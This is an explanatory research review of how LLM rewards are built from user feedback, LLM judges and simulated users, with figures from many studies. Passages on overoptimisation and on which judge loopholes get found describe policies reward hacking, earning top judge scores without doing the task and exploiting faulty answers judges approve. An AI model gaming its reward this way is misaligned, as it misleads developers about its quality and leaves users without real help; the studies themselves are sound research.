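WildReward reduces each complaint to a number, which seems wasteful because it discards the content. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether keeping the content helps. They took requests from WildChat and LMSYS whose answers had drawn a complaint, and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one given only the user's request and one given the original answer and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other.

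GPT-4o-mini is much stronger than either model, so any answers it writes should help. To measure the value of the feedback, we have to compare the two kinds of answer. The team also trained on answers to randomly chosen requests, to see whether it helps to concentrate on requests that had gone wrong. GPT-4 judged the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat, averaged over five runs:

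| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, written from the request | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests with complaints, written from the request | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests with complaints, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

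The complaint improved both models on MT-Bench, the easier benchmark, and made both worse on WildBench, the harder one. On WildBench, Mistral lost about 20 points and Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. The results with LMSYS data were similar, except that the complaint made no difference to Mistral on MT-Bench. A simpler method, which raised the probability of praised responses and lowered that of criticised ones, also gave mixed results.

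The team suggests that WildBench questions include detailed requirements, and that a model trained to guess users' unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The training data makes this plausible. When a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later says it should be vegan, the training example pairs a vegan recipe with the original request, which didn't mention a diet. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to add requirements the user hasn't stated.

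Labelling errors may have worsened the results. Human annotators agreed with only 30 percent of the negative labels that the team's classifier gave to messages in the densely annotated conversations, though they agreed with 69 percent on an easier set. If the classifier did as badly on the training data, many of the messages it labelled as negative were ordinary next requests. An answer rewritten to address an unrelated later message would probably be worse than one written from scratch.

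### When the judge missed the repair

A year later, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued that the feedback was good and the evaluation was flawed. They had two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty responses with and without feedback, and the revisions with feedback fixed the fault more often. The faulty responses were 2,000 answers to which they had deliberately added a fault and 1,000 real cases from a public collection of conversations.

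They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback, much as other researchers evaluate such methods. On real complaints, the judge preferred the larger model's revision written without feedback in 55 percent of cases and the one written with feedback in 33 percent. For the smaller model, the figures were 52 and 35 percent. A researcher who saw only these preferences would conclude that feedback makes responses worse.

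The evidence against the judge is strongest where the researchers planted the fault, because there is no doubt about what was wrong. For the larger model, there were 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback removed the fault. The judge should have chosen that revision every time, but it did so in 55 percent of cases. For the smaller model, it chose correctly in 81 percent of 574 such cases.

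The researchers attribute this difference to the judge's ability. Faults that a small model cannot repair unaided are often easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those that Gemini 3 Flash cannot repair unaided tend to be hard for Gemini 3.1 Pro too. To check this explanation, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the smaller model's revisions. It chose correctly in 88 percent of cases where it could repair the fault unaided, and in 72 percent of cases where it had needed the feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, such as formatting and tone, which judges seem to favor.

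If this is right, it is harder to replace users with a judge. A model would learn most from complaints about faults it can't detect, and a judge similar to the model will often fail to detect when those faults have been fixed.

The findings on real complaints are weaker. The LLM that decided whether a revision had resolved a complaint agreed with a human annotator much less on real complaints than on planted faults. It also based its decision on whether the revision followed the user's feedback, which favors a model that has read the feedback, even if the user was mistaken. In some of the cases counted as errors by the comparing judge, that judge may have been right to prefer the other answer.

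The experiment also used only part of the feedback. The researchers removed praise and the roughly half of complaints that a model had classified as personal. A person who reviewed 165 of the model's classifications agreed with 86 percent. The discarded complaints may be valuable for personalisation, but only in a model that takes the user's identity as an input.

### Why the two findings can both be true

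Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps a model revise a response when the feedback is in its context. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether training on such revisions makes a model better at new requests. Feedback can improve the revision without improving responses to new requests. The nurse's complaint helps the model repair her letter, but its value for other people's letters depends on whether the model learns to keep the qualifications or only to mention a licence.

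A biased judge could explain some of the losses on WildBench, but the bias would probably have to differ between the benchmarks, because GPT-4 scored both with the same judging prompt and gave the models trained with complaints higher scores on MT-Bench. It could differ because WildBench is harder, and judges may make more mistakes on harder questions. Filtering out personal and mislabelled complaints, training on the rest, and scoring the result on tasks with checkable answers would settle this, but neither paper does so. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold in training, but they did not train any models.

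Shi and colleagues got a more encouraging result from training on user complaints in WildChat, which they turned into 20,281 pairs of responses. In one version, the rejected response was the one the user had complained about, and GPT-4 wrote the preferred response using its own summary of what the user wanted. In another version, the model being trained wrote both responses. The team compared training on these pairs with training on UltraFeedback, a dataset with prompts from public instruction collections, where GPT-4 picked the better of two responses without user feedback.

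Both kinds of data helped by similar amounts. On Arena-Hard, the score of Microsoft's small Phi 3 model rose from 15.4 to 32.4 percent with GPT-4's responses to user complaints, and to 30.5 percent with the UltraFeedback version. For Llama 3 and Qwen 2, the gap between the two was 0.3 points. When the models wrote their own responses, the advantage of the user data was between 1.4 and 6.9 points. The datasets differ in prompts as well as preferences, so this advantage may come from users' requests rather than their complaints. The study lacks the control that Liu, Zhang and Choi used, in which a model answers the same requests without seeing the complaints.

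The team also found that GPT-4, acting as a judge, often rated a default answer above one written to suit the user, until they gave it the user's preferences as a checklist. When GPT-4 had the checklist, Llama 3 trained on the user data beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 50.8 percent of comparisons on held-out WildChat requests. Without the checklist, the model trained on user data won 45.5 percent and lost 38.8 percent.

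### Satisfied users who do not react

Even if every reaction were labeled accurately, the data would still leave out users who didn't react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) studies this problem for signals such as clicks and copying. A user who copies a response presumably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it just as much.

Suppose 100 people ask for a drug's standard dosage and another 100 ask for encouragement before a job interview. In each group, 80 are satisfied with the response. Of the satisfied people, 40 in the first group copy the dosage into their notes, but only 4 in the second group copy the encouragement.

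| | Dosage | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 80 | 80 |
| Copied the response | 40 | 4 |
| Satisfied but did not copy | 40 | 76 |
| Dissatisfied | 20 | 20 |

A reward model that treats "not copied" as "not liked" will predict 0.40 for the dosage and 0.04 for the encouragement, although both satisfied the same number of people. This is selection bias, because the chance that a satisfied user reacts depends on the kind of response. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write things that people copy, and Meta's policy learned to say goodbye for much the same reason.

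Follow-up messages can have the same bias, even if the developer discards the neutral ones. Suppose that code and poems also satisfy 80 people in 100. Of the 20 dissatisfied programmers, 10 complain because they need the code to work, while only 4 of the 80 satisfied ones say thanks. Of the 100 poetry readers, 2 complain and 8 say thanks. The share of positive feedback is then 29 percent for code and 80 percent for poems, so a reward model like WildReward would learn that people dislike code.

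ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, tries to separate satisfaction from the tendency to react. Let p be the probability that a response satisfies the user and t the probability that the user is in a mood or situation to react. The model assumes that a copy happens only when both are true:

P(copy) = p × t

If a response wasn't copied, the user may have been satisfied but passive. The probability of this is:

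P(satisfied, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For the dosage, p is 0.8 and t is 0.5, so the result is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 percent. For the encouragement, t is 0.05 and the result is 79 percent. These match the table, where 40 of the 60 people who didn't copy the dosage were satisfied, as were 76 of the 96 who didn't copy the encouragement.

In practice the developer knows neither p nor t, so ImplicitRM estimates them together:

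1. Two small networks, attached to a language model, estimate p and t for each response.
2. Every copied response counts as satisfying. Each uncopied one counts as partly satisfying and partly not, in the proportions given by the current estimates.
3. The network for p learns from these partial labels, and the network for t learns in the same way from partial labels for whether the user was ready to react.
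4. The process repeats with the new estimates. At the end, the network for p serves as the reward model.

### What the correction assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the one a developer would use if everyone's satisfaction were known. The proof assumes that the probabilities in the second step are already correct, which is a demanding condition.

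It's hard to see how copies alone could guarantee this. A copy rate of 40 percent fits a response that satisfies 80 percent of users, if half of the satisfied users react. It fits equally well if the response satisfies 50 percent and 80 percent of them react, or if it satisfies 40 percent and all of them react. The formula depends only on the product of p and t, so swapping their values doesn't change the fit. To separate them, the developer needs other information, such as direct answers from a sample of users, or a feature of the situation that affects copying but not satisfaction.

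The model also assumes that users never copy a response they dislike, but someone might paste a faulty answer into a complaint. It further assumes that, for a given prompt and response, a user's satisfaction is independent of their readiness to react, but a delighted user is probably more likely to copy or share a response than one who is merely content.

The experiments used existing ratings of responses by people or GPT-4, taken from three datasets, rather than real clicks or copies. The team divided the ratings into good and bad and hid some of the good ones to imitate users who don't react. They then measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained (R²).

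| Dataset | Missing reactions treated as negative | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the assumption that silence means dissatisfaction, which several older methods also drop. ImplicitRM adds a smaller gain. According to an LLM judge, a policy trained with ImplicitRM's reward on the safety dataset also gave safe responses more often than one trained with the naive reward.

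However, the team appears to have hidden the good ratings at random, so every good response had the same chance of a visible reaction. This tests how well the method handles missing reactions, but not how well it handles reaction rates that differ between kinds of response, as in the dosage example. Those differences are the main reason for estimating t separately. In a harder test, the team would have hidden a larger share of the good ratings for some kinds of response than for others.

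The simulated reactions were also far more common than real ones. Even in the sparsest simulated setting, 10 percent of good responses received a visible reaction. At Meta, users put hearts on about 0.1 percent of messages. Even if only one response in ten had satisfied them, about 1 percent of those satisfying responses would have received a heart.

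## Whether LLM judges can stand in for users

Most users never react to a response. An LLM judge could supply the missing feedback if it could predict what they thought. But a judge that predicts satisfaction well on ordinary responses could still be a poor reward for training. As training changes the policy, its responses become unlike those used to test the judge, and training reinforces whatever the judge overrates.

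### A research tool tested first with judges, then with people

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested one system with both LLM judges and real users. They built MyScholarQA, a "deep research" tool that finds scientific papers and writes a long report with citations. The tool first infers a profile of the user's knowledge, style and opinions from papers the user chose. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions that fit the profile, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report that follows the actions the user accepted.

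The first test used only simulated users, which the team created by pairing research questions with computer scientists' publications. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. It chose personalised actions over generic ones more than 90 percent of the time, and the tool's reports came first or second among six systems on four of five measures. The judge also applied its criteria reliably. One of the researchers rated samples without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it in 82 to 97 percent of cases on the yes-or-no criteria.

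The team then interviewed 21 computer scientists who already used deep research tools. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and participants brought five papers and three questions of their own. They made 1,044 judgments of profile statements, proposed actions and the way reports carried those actions out. They were satisfied in 73 percent of cases. One of the researchers sorted the complaints into 20 kinds, of which nine were common:

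| Part of the output | What users disliked | Share of complaints about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that did not fit their field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A claim about all their work that was true of only some | 17.9% |
| Profile | A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | A contrast that misdescribed them | 12.2% |
| Actions | Too narrow | 43.8% |
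| Actions | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
| Report | Wrong format or style | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an accepted action ignored | 22.8% |

The earlier test had caught none of these problems. The judge had applied its criteria well, but the criteria left out much of what users cared about. Some of the rarer complaints would be hard to turn into criteria. For example, users rejected profile statements that were true but unimportant to them, and actions they didn't trust the tool to carry out.

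### Judges compared with always answering "liked"

Once the team knew what users disliked, they could tell judges what to look for. For each of the nine problems, they took the outputs users had disliked for that reason and matched each with two outputs the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other for its similar style. Four LLM judges received the material the user had seen, a definition of the problem and six examples, and predicted whether the user had liked each output.

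Two of every three outputs were liked, so always answering "liked" would be right 67 percent of the time (the majority-class baseline). None of the four judges did significantly better than this on any of the nine problems. Changing the number of examples or removing the definitions did not help.

The result is discouraging, but the judges' labels may still carry some information about what users dislike. Suppose a judge sees 100 disliked outputs and 200 liked ones, and flags 50 of each as disliked. It is right 200 times out of 300, the same as a baseline that labels every output as liked. But half of the outputs it flagged were disliked, compared with a third overall. A reward needs to rank responses, and this judge could do so a little better than chance, while the baseline cannot rank them at all.

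The samples were also small. With 50 outputs, a judge would have to be right about 80 percent of the time to beat 67 percent at the usual level of significance, and the team used a stricter level because they ran many tests. The team could easily have missed a judge that was modestly better than 67 percent.

The study also covers only one tool and 21 people in one field, and the judges were off-the-shelf models. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt or judge might do better, and suggest training a reward model on real users' data. They still recommend LLM judges as a preliminary check, but object to stopping there, as most researchers do. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major 2025 language-processing conference, only two included a study with real end users.

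### Other tests against users' ratings

If judges fail because they lack information about the user, providing it should help, as it did in the planning study described earlier. Wang and colleagues used a subset of 20 users to measure how much each change to the judge contributed, with a weighted kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones.

| Judge | Information about the user | Weighted kappa |
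|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No summary of past ratings | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Summary of past ratings | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Summary, with scores adjusted to the user's scale | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Summary, with scores adjusted to the user's scale | 0.42 |

The summary of past ratings helped most. The stronger model helped too, so some of the shortfall in older studies may disappear as judges improve. This kind of judge reduces the need for real feedback, but it works only for people who have already rated some responses.

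A judge did somewhat better in *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2025 test with 47 listeners. The judge was given a written summary of each person's listening history, and it identified 66 percent of the episodes that clashed strongly with the person's tastes. But it also approved episodes that the listener did not, and these made up 17 percent of all the episodes.

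Judges look better still when researchers compare them with people who only read the conversations. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people read pairs of dialogues and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying. Two LLM judges agreed with these readers 59 percent of the time on average, while the readers agreed with each other 47 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement between judges and readers arose because the readers often declared ties and the judges rarely did. With ties removed, the figures rose to 76 and 65 percent. These judges could replace the readers, but the readers were only guessing at the user's opinion, and earlier studies found such guesses unreliable for single conversations.

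Evidence from live products is harder to interpret. *From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues, studied an Amazon chatbot whose users rated only 3 to 4 percent of its answers. An LLM-based system scored answers on six qualities, including relevance and support from sources. The team estimated how these scores related to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used that estimate to predict how an update had changed satisfaction among all users.

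For questions on one theme, the ratings and the predictions both showed a decline, but the predicted decline was less than a tenth as large. Across all questions, the ratings showed an improvement while the predictions showed a decline. Zhao and colleagues attribute the conflict to bias in who chooses to rate, and regard the predictions as more representative. They may be right, but the study has no independent measure of satisfaction to confirm this. The apparent improvement is also doubtful because it is based on 134 ratings. In the full monthly counts, the share of positive ratings fell slightly, from 17 to 15 percent.

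Like outside annotators, an LLM judge that rates single responses poorly may still be good enough to compare whole systems. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they use their judge to compare seven recent models on 300 planning requests, but no users rated the new responses to confirm the ranking.

### Learning a rubric from likes and dislikes

A developer can also use real users' reactions to decide what a judge should look for. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, did this with a method called SPUR, which uses GPT-4 at each step:

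1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users marked with a like or a dislike, and lists up to three ways each user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses these lists, one batch at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
3. For a new conversation, it decides which signs are present and scores each from 1 to 10 for its likely effect on the user. Signs that are absent get 0.

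The satisfaction score is then:

score = sum over signs of satisfaction − sum over signs of dissatisfaction

If a user's thanks get 7, a curious follow-up question gets 4 and a rephrased request gets 3, the score is 7 + 4 − 3 = 8.

SPUR, an LLM-based method, learned a rubric from about 400 labelled conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. On other conversations, it predicted the user's like or dislike with 78.4 percent accuracy. GPT-4 with a handwritten prompt reached 76.6 percent, so the labelled conversations added little. Both did better than two older methods, which scored 69.5 percent, apparently by giving every conversation the more common label.

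SPUR had an easier task than the judges in the deep research study because it reads the user's own messages, including any thanks or complaints. That makes it useful for measuring satisfaction in logs, but it can't score a new response before a user has replied. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar method on planning responses without the user's next message, its scores correlated only 0.13 with users' ratings.

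Lin and colleagues also tested a conventional reward model, trained on preferences between responses. When it labeled conversations "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", it was right only 34.6 percent of the time. They conclude that such models cannot stand in for user satisfaction. But its precision and recall match those of a classifier that gives every conversation the same label. Such a model's score has no natural zero, so a badly placed cut-off between the two labels could produce this result even if the model ranked the conversations well.

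Rubrics also need to be relearned for each product. On three sets of booking and recommendation dialogues, rubrics learned from each set scored 9 to 21 percent higher than the Copilot rubric on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. People booking a table get annoyed for different reasons than people asking general questions.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A small set of human labels can improve a judge considerably. *AutoMetrics* (2025) builds evaluators from about 80 labelled examples, and these had up to 33 percent higher rank correlation with human ratings than existing methods. In one case study with AI agents, optimising for these evaluators worked at least as well as optimising for a reward that a program could check. The paper warns that evaluators built from too narrow a dataset may learn patterns specific to that dataset, and recommends that experts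 remove criteria that fit the labels only by coincidence.

Fine-tuning on human labels can also make a lenient judge stricter. The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that assessed whether a recommendation system had identified shoppers' interests correctly. Before fine-tuning, the judge approved nearly all the correct interests, but a third of its approvals were wrong. Fine-tuning reduced that share to a fifth and raised accuracy from 68 to 77 percent. The labels came from annotators, as they do in much of this research, so they bring the judge's assessments closer to those of annotators and only indirectly to those of users.

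If the aim is to estimate an average, a developer can leave the judge alone and correct its result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use human labels to estimate how often a judge approves good responses and how often it approves bad ones. Suppose it approves 90 percent of the responses that satisfy users and 30 percent of those that don't. If θ is the share of satisfying responses, the judge's overall approval rate will be:

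approval rate = 0.9 × θ + 0.3 × (1 − θ)

If the judge approves 66 percent of a chatbot's responses, then θ = (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60. The chatbot satisfies users 60 percent of the time, which is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's approval rate.

Such corrections can reverse a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a student adds a plain-writing mode to an application. The judge favours long answers and the mode makes answers shorter, so its scores show no benefit. The student then has people label a random sample of the answers and uses the difference between their scores and the judge's to correct the comparison. The corrected result shows that the mode helps.

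A corrected average helps compare systems, but it doesn't supply a better reward for each response. Lowering every score by the same amount, for example, has no effect on training with GRPO. To improve the reward, labels have to change which responses the judge ranks higher. The correction also represents only the people who supplied the labels. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes another calibration method and warns that it may not protect groups missing from the calibration data.

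Training can also change the judge's error rates. Suppose the policy learns to write unsatisfying responses that the judge tends to approve, so the judge's approval rate for unsatisfying responses rises from 30 to 80 percent, while it still approves 90 percent of satisfying ones. If only half of the responses satisfy users, the judge will approve 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 85 percent. The old correction turns this into (0.85 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 92 percent satisfied. The developer would see a large improvement even though users were becoming less happy.

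### Overoptimisation

This is an example of overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped improving. In a 2022 study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of human preferences and trained other reward models on its labels. When they trained policies on the other models' scores, those scores kept rising, but the first model's scores for the policies eventually fell.

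A weak judge can still help at first. Suppose its scores have a correlation of 0.36 with satisfaction, as the best judge's did in the planning study, and that both roughly follow a bell curve. Responses that score one standard deviation above average will then be about 0.36 standard deviations more satisfying than average. The rest of their higher score is the judge's error. But the correlation describes the responses that people rated before training. A policy that learns to write responses the judge overrates can raise the score much further without making users more satisfied, and may even make them less satisfied.

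### Reasoning judges and a stronger judge's approval

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used a similar design to test whether judges that write out their reasoning resist this problem. They treated the judgments of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the "gold-standard" judge, as correct. It labelled about 164,000 examples, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges, some with written reasoning and some without. These smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training policies built on three small models. Throughout training, the gold-standard judge scored the policies on 1,000 separate prompts.

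All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely reward hacking. Most of them reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Policies trained with the main reasoning judges looked far better, and the gold-standard judge also gave them high and rising scores.

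| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge before policy training | Gold-standard judge's assessment of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold-standard judge's examples | 86.0 | Failed to reach high scores |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 85.9 | High |
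| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold-standard judge | 89.3 | High |

An agreement score of 100 in the table is perfect. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement but produced policies with high scores. Rubrics raised the larger judge's agreement but did not prevent reward hacking. The important factor seems to have been learning from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, at enough length. Judges trained to reason briefly produced weaker policies.

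The team then read the responses and found that the policies had learned to get high scores without doing the task. The Llama policy they examined most closely used this strategy consistently in more than 100 responses. Both the training judge and the gold-standard judge scored it highly. The gold-standard judge's scores had climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then risen sharply, probably because the policies had learned the strategy. Even after the team rewrote its instructions to target the strategy, the gold-standard judge failed to detect it.

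It also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6 percent, compared with 85.2 for Gemini 2.5. The same policy scored 39.1 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 86.2 on those prompts, just behind OpenAI's o3.

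Much of the evidence for every source of reward comes from studies that use a second LLM to judge the trained policy. When an LLM judge also supplied the reward, a high score from the second judge is reassuring only if the two have different weaknesses. Earlier experiments with user feedback found that a judge can also score a response too low, by overlooking a repair that the user had asked for.

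Because a language model supplied the "truth" throughout, the study measures loss of agreement between judges, not loss of user satisfaction. A person who asked for an essay and didn't get one would presumably notice, so even occasional human checks should catch an exploit this blatant. They might miss a subtler one, such as a confident tone that hides an error. A policy can also exploit users' reactions, as Meta's did when it learned to say goodbye.

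### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

Developers would prefer to find a judge's weaknesses before training. They can test what a judge wrongly approves, but most judges have several weaknesses and a policy may never stumble on some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the risk depends on the policy as well as the judge. They define a weakness's exposure as:

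exposure = how often the policy produces the faulty response × how often the judge approves it

In the experiments, the policy wrote 256 responses at each training step. If it produces one kind of empty answer 2 percent of the time and the judge approves 60 percent of those, that kind will earn about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewards per step. If the judge approves another kind 90 percent of the time but the policy produces it only 0.5 percent of the time, that kind will earn about 1.2. Training should therefore reinforce the first kind sooner, even though the judge is worse at detecting the second.

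The team tested this on mathematics problems with seven judges and 14 known kinds of faulty answer. A hidden, rule-based checker determined which answers were correct. The policy exploited a weakness in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the weakness it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That weakness had the highest approval rate in only six of those runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only two.

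Of two related judges, the more accurate one was easier to exploit. Before training, it was 97.9 percent accurate and the other was 93.3 percent accurate, but policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. High average accuracy offers little protection if the policy can easily produce outputs that the judge gets wrong.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's arithmetic helps explain this. If the judge approves a share q of the eight responses in a group, an approved response receives an adjusted reward of:

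√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

On hard problems, the judges approved about 20 percent of responses early in training, which gives an approved response an adjusted reward of 1.9. On easy problems, they approved about 64 percent, which gives 0.7. When honest attempts seldom succeed, training more strongly reinforces a faulty answer that wins approval.

The method predicts the first weakness a policy will exploit but not what comes later, when the policy may switch to a weakness with a higher approval rate. The team blocked one weakness in each of four runs and correctly predicted in advance which would come next in three of them. They also had to teach the policy to produce faulty answers, because the untrained model had done so in only 19 of 174,760 responses. A larger policy might find weaknesses that nobody has listed.

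No users took part in the audit because the problems had correct answers to check against. User satisfaction can't be checked this way. To apply the same audit to the nurse's cover letter, a developer would need to know how often the policy drops a qualification and how often the judge approves a letter the applicant would reject. The developer can estimate the first rate by reading samples of the policy's letters, but estimating the second requires asking applicants.

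## Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Asking real applicants about thousands of shortened letters is slow and expensive, so a developer may ask simulated applicants instead. The standard for a simulator depends on its use. One that tests an assistant should behave like a person, and one that scores responses should rate them as a person would. One used for training should ultimately be judged by whether people prefer the resulting assistant.

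### Customers played by people and by models

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with human ones in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. The customer gets written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and an AI agent handles the request using a database and a list of company policies. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks the database at the end. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks, then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was always the agent in the main comparison.

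The team measured four kinds of behaviour:

- Communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- Information pattern, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early.
- Clarification, which covers doubts, questions and pushback.
- Error reaction, such as frustration, accusations or a change of approach.

GPT-4o, in the role of the customer, differed from people in all four. The table gives the share of customers' messages with each feature.

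| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and later was not sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and confirmed the order number and the refund method. The person needed eight messages and GPT-4o needed three.

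The team scored each behaviour by how closely the simulator's rate M matched the human rate H:

overlap = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If 20 percent of people's messages show a behaviour and only 5 percent of the simulator's do, the overlap is 100 × 2 × 5 / 25 = 40. A simulator that showed the behaviour in 80 percent of messages would also score 40, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. Rates of 1 and 0.25 percent would give 40 too, although few people would notice that difference in conversation. Rare behaviours, such as accusing the agent, therefore affect the result as much as common ones. Because the rates are averages, the measure cannot distinguish a few customers who are always rude from many who are occasionally rude.

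The User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four cover the kinds of behaviour described above. The fifth reflects how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its rate with people, and the sixth how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, with 45.1 for style, 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for error reaction, 88.1 for success rates and 74.3 for ratings. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7 overall. Simulators did worst on style, where none scored above 60.8, compared with 87.4 for people.

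Most general-purpose simulators also made the agent's job easier. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. An agent has less to do when the customer volunteers every detail and stays patient after a mistake.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the simulator what to change didn't work well either. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human rate of 11 percent. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human rate of 6 percent, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

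Training a simulator on human conversations may work better than prompting. Phan and colleagues report that MIMESIS, their trained simulator, beat GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on this index. They also found that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 82 to 84 percent of tasks when those three models played the customer. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was within about 10 points of the 63.6 percent reported for human customers. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6 percent with a GPT-5.2 agent. If both figures come from the same conversations, part of the gap between simulated and human customers exists because GPT-5.5 is a stronger agent, rather than because simulated customers are easier.

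The human participants in the comparison were crowd workers paid to play customers, and none of them owned a faulty air purifier. Real customers with money at stake might explain more, persist longer or get angrier. The team also used GPT-5 to filter out conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. This filter may have removed some of the vague or uncooperative behaviour that simulators lack.

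### Users with tasks of their own

WildChat avoids the problem of role-play because its users brought their own tasks to ChatGPT. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat to test 24 simulators. Each simulator received the user's goal from each conversation and pursued it in conversation with a recent Qwen assistant.

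The comparison had three steps:

1. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background, responded to the assistant and wrote.
2. The team converted the descriptions to numerical representations and sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour.
3. They compared the share of real and simulated conversations in each group, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 when the shares are identical and rises as they differ.

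A simulator has to reproduce the mix of users to do well on this measure, so it can't just make every user moderately polite. To check the groups, 15 people looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one group and one from another, and correctly picked the odd one out 87 percent of the time.

The table shows how far some of the simulators diverge from real users. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

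| Simulated user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to simulate people | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B, trained on WildChat | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was closest to people on coding, and UserLM-8B was closest on writing. However, UserLM-8B had an advantage because its training data overlaps with the test conversations.

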